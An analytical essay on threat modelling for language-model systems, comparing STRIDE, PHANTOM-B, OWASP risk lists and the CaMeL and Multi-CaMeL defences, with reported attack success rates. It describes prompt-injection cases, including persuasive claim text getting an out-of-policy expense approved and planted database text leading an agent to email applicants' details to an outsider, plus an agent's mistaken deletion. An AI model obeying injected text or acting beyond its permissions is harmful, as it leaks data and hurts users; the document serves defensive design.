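*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the procedure that Microsoft's security engineers developed. A team first draws a data-flow diagram. Circles represent processes (running programs), parallel lines data stores such as files and databases, arrows data flows, and rectangles interactors, which are the people and outside systems at the edges. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. According to Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, every flow that crosses a trust boundary needs authentication, authorisation and validation.

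The team then goes through the diagram with STRIDE, a checklist whose name comes from the initials of six threats.

| Threat | Meaning | Elements to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Processes, interactors |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Processes, flows, stores |
| Repudiation | Doing something and plausibly denying it | Processes, interactors |
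| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | Processes, flows, stores |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Processes, flows, stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | Processes |

Drawing the diagram can itself expose an assumption. Hernan and colleagues use the example of a fictional company that collects accounting files from its sales staff and analyses them in a central database. In the first diagram, data enters the database but nobody reads it. The customer had not mentioned any readers because they were not part of the problem it wanted solved. But somebody would read the data, so the designers had to decide who was allowed to.

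The checklist also produces many irrelevant threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for one tiny diagram and says many or most of them are not meaningful. Someone who knows the system has to decide which ones matter.

### Why the diagram can stay the same when a model arrives

A data flow diagram shows an expense office's form parser as a circle. If the firm replaces the parser with a language model, the diagram and the six STRIDE threats stay the same, so a team that has already worked through them has little reason to repeat the analysis. The team could therefore miss that the model may return 40.00 for an amount entered as "about forty", which the parser rejected.

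Replacing the clerk with a model changes the diagram if the clerk was included in it. A clerk is an interactor, so STRIDE covers only whether someone could impersonate the clerk and whether the clerk could deny approving a claim. A model is a process, which adds four more threats. None of the six covers a failure to question an implausible claim, such as one for a sandwich priced at 412.00.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* shows how a careful threat model can leave out a trust failure. Their diagram has 33 data flows. They considered drawing the model as a data store but chose a process, because it acts on its inputs and could gain excessive permissions. They left overreliance on the model out of scope and assumed that its outputs were trustworthy. That limit is reasonable for a paper about attacks, but a hospital that used the same scope would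 have nowhere to record the risk that the model invents an allergy.

Trust boundaries can also hide gaps. Nagaraja and Bahsi write that analysts generally don't directly analyse components inside a boundary, because they count as trusted. Cline owned both its triage bot and its release workflow, and the dangerous connection between them was a shared cache. Hernan and colleagues warn that joining systems often violates the assumptions each one was built on, and that nobody can yet show that components that are safe separately stay safe when combined.

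One remedy is to write the assumptions down. When Adam Shostack joined Microsoft, its threat modelling process had 17 steps and began with a list of all assumptions, according to *How could LLMs change threat modeling* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. But people cannot list an assumption that has never occurred to them. A more practical rule would be to redo the analysis whenever a language model replaces a person or a program, even if the diagram looks the same.

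### Methods made for language models

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers a checklist for the parts of a system that use a language model. The checklist is named after the initials of eight threats.

| Threat | What it covers | What the team should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that the model treats as an instruction | How could someone do this here? |
| Hallucination | Output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense | What if there is more of it than we hoped? |
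| Anthropomorphization | Treating the model as a thinking being, for instance by expecting guilt to restrain it | Are we doing this? |
| Non-explainability | Having no reliable account of why the model gave an answer | When must we justify an output, and to whom? |
| Training issues | Poor or deliberately poisoned training data | What if the data is bad, by accident or by design? |
| Over-reliance | Accepting results without oversight because that is cheaper or shifts responsibility | What does the model decide, and what does it control? |
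| Missing security engineering | Ordinary security work that nobody did | Have we done the rest, including a threat model of the whole system? |
| Biases | Skewed output, including unlawful discrimination | Which biases does the model have, and can we accept them here? |

In Shostack's example of prompt injection, an expense system approves an out-of-policy hotel stay because the claim contains persuasive text and only the model enforces the policy. Over-reliance and hallucination matter more for the cases here because they cover failures that need no attacker. The white paper deliberately leaves out defences. Shostack rates PHANTOM-B as easier to learn and use than most alternatives, but reports no trial of it. Shostack recommends that teams decide by trying it.

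In its 2026 guidance on AI risk, Microsoft tells teams to start with what they want to protect, including users' trust and the correctness of outputs, and to decide early what the system must never do. Teams should then establish which outside sources feed the model, "under what trust assumptions", where a person must approve an action, and how the system enforces that approval. The guidance covers accidents as well as attacks. Microsoft says AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components, where control is implied but not enforced. This fits the cases well, but Microsoft's only support for the claim is that many teams find it true.

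In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) propose having a language model draft the threat model from design documents and earlier threat models, then redraft it whenever the architecture changes. This could help with threat models that nobody updates. So far they have tried one prompt on ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo with a simple application, and it responded by offering a choice of frameworks. A person would still have to review each draft and could approve it without noticing a missing threat. The researchers plan an automatic quality score but acknowledge that there are no established measures to base it on.

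The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of risks that teams can use as checklists. In its latest list for language-model applications, published in August, OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a separate list for agents that includes abuse of identity and privilege, and confident explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions.

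The August list is unusual because it was tested against incident records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, meaning wrong output that people or programs act on. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and finished seventh overall.

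Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if the list were based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, as Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub suggests, or if victims seldom noticed.

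### Instagram's recovery tool as a worked example

Meta has not published the design of its recovery tool, so this diagram is a reconstruction from Meta's letter to Nebraska. The table applies STRIDE and questions based on OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to each element.

| Element | STRIDE question | Question from OWASP's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person asking for help (interactor) | Spoofing: how do we know this is the owner? | Whose permissions does the tool use on this person's behalf? |
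| AI support tool (process) | Elevation of privilege: can a stranger use the tool's power over accounts? | Which functions can the tool call, and does it need them all? |
| Code that sends reset links (process) | Elevation of privilege: can a request from the tool hand over an account? | **Does this code check every request, or rely on the tool?** |
| Account record with the owner's address (store) | Tampering: who can change the address? | Can the tool write to this record? |
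| Mailbox that receives the link (interactor) | **Spoofing: how do we know this mailbox is the owner's?** | – |
| Login page (process) | Spoofing: is a new password enough to get in? | – |

Either question in bold exposes the gap. The only good answer to the mailbox question is that the reset code compares the typed address with the account record, which requires an arrow on the diagram from the record to the code. The faulty path made no effective comparison, so a team that drew what the software actually did would have found nothing to justify that arrow. OWASP's advice also implies that the reset code should make this comparison, because it tells developers to put authorisation in the system that carries out the action instead of letting a model decide.

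Meta says it intended the system to compare the address in a reset request with the one on file. A team working from that design would have included the check in its diagram and marked the threat as handled. Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it operates, not as the design documents describe it. To do this, teams should test each answer in the threat model, in this case by submitting a reset request with an address that is not on file.

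In the version of events that Krebs on Security (2026) reported, the bot first added the thief's address to the account. The question about the account record covers this version.

PHANTOM-B would lead to the failure less directly. A team might spend most of its time on prompt injection, which the thieves did not need. By asking what the model controls, the team should find the reset function, and by asking about missing security engineering, it would return to a method such as STRIDE. But Shostack limits PHANTOM-B to the parts of a system that use a model, and Meta said its bug was in a separate code path.

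### What the methods would catch elsewhere

Threat modelling would have most easily caught the problem with Cline's triage bot. Microsoft tells teams to begin by mapping where untrusted data enters, and the bot took in text from anyone with a GitHub account. Tampering with the shared cache is a standard STRIDE question, but a team would have considered it only if someone had included the cache in the system diagram. A review of excessive permissions would have found the problem at both PocketOS and Amazon, although PocketOS could have reviewed its token only if someone had remembered it existed.

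The gap in Copilot's audit log is a textbook case of repudiation, since a user could read a file and later deny it. Copilot's label fault is a case of information disclosure, which Microsoft already had a rule against, so only a test would have found the bug. EchoLeak is more discouraging, because Microsoft had anticipated such attacks and its safeguards still failed. OWASP cites EchoLeak as the example of a hijacked agent in its list for agents, but it published that list six months after the flaw became public, and any checklist looks better when applied to failures that helped to shape it.

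STRIDE would miss the failures that depended on a signature. PHANTOM-B and Microsoft's guidance both cover over-reliance, so a team building an AI scribe should at least ask what happens if a doctor signs a note without reading it. The team would probably answer that a clinician reviews every note, and list the signature as a safeguard. They would also need to know how many errors reviewers catch, which nobody has measured for scribes.

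A lawyer or conference referee who opens a chatbot is not building a system, so there is no design stage at which anyone would draw a diagram to look for threats. Also, none of PHANTOM-B's eight threats clearly covers the loss of independence when several referees consult the same model.

### Keeping untrusted text away from authority

A team that finds that untrusted text can reach a powerful tool still has to address the problem. A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, but designers can build a similar separation between instructions and data around the model. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed using one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this design into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025.

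Suppose a user asks an assistant to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. In CaMeL, a privileged model receives only that request and writes a short program to fetch the notes, summarise them and send the result. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary but cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program is never given the notes.

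Ordinary code runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this code labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and applies security policies before every tool use. A policy could stop private data from going to anyone not allowed to read it. The labels derive from the capabilities that Hardy wanted for his compiler. *CaMeLoT* adds to this design by verifying the program before it runs.

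*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in task performance when several agents work together. The researchers tested five models, with 949 attacks per model in each arrangement, and measured task performance on a separate set of 112 professional tasks.

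| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Fewer tasks completed, all five models | Fewer tasks completed, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | About 14 points |

CaMeL's drawbacks arise partly because the privileged model must write its program before seeing any data, so it cannot adjust the plan to what it finds. How much CaMeL helps also depends on the model. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might still have worked.

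The attacks that succeeded even when every agent ran CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent treated a piece of text as untrusted data but then passed it to a second agent as part of an instruction, which the second agent trusted. In one demonstration of this, text planted in a database of job applicants led a notification agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

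Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general. If one agent can read untrusted data and then give another agent an instruction based on it, some legitimate request will make the first agent do so, and the second agent's plan will depend on the untrusted data. Hernan and colleagues described this danger, in which safe components become unsafe once joined. To address it, Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its code rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

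A system that separates instructions from data can still act on false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false information instead of commands. These attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies, while injected instructions succeeded in less than 1% of attempts even with no defence. In the expense office, the false data could be a forged total on a receipt. CaMeL could stop the system from following instructions on the receipt, but someone at the firm would still need to notice that the total was wrong.

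Filters that try to recognise malicious text can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one such filter cut the share of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. It blocked every attack in a fixed set, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The models and tasks differ from those in the CaMeL study, so the results are not directly comparable. *AutoDojo* also found that attacks generally succeeded more often when users left more of the decision to the agent.

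Of the ten failures, a design like CaMeL fits Cline and EchoLeak best, because in both a stranger's text reached a model that could act on it or send data out. It would not have helped Instagram, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and the thief was the user. It also would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, whose mistaken deletion was not caused by anyone else's text.

### Whether threat modelling prevents incidents

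None of the methods described here comes with evidence that teams using it have fewer incidents. Hernan and colleagues admit that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Jedrzejewski and colleagues found the same gap in 2025, and added that nobody has validated methods for language-model applications in industry. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and applies threat modelling to several typical uses of language models. This shows how to use the method but does not test whether it prevents harm.

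The closest thing to evidence for STRIDE is experience from training. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) says the company used to ask staff to brainstorm threats and found that this "works a lot better with some structure". That is believable, but it is an instructor's impression of how people find threats, not evidence about what later goes wrong.

Microsoft has included threat modelling in its development process for many years, and Copilot still had all three failures. This record is hard to interpret because nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its threat model for Copilot covered those failures, or how many other faults the process prevented.

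A useful first experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give the same design, with known gaps, to teams using STRIDE, PHANTOM-B or no method, and count the gaps each team found. One of the gaps should come from replacing a clerk with a model. To learn whether finding more gaps leads to fewer incidents, researchers would have to follow real products for years, and companies would have to report failures they now have little reason to disclose.
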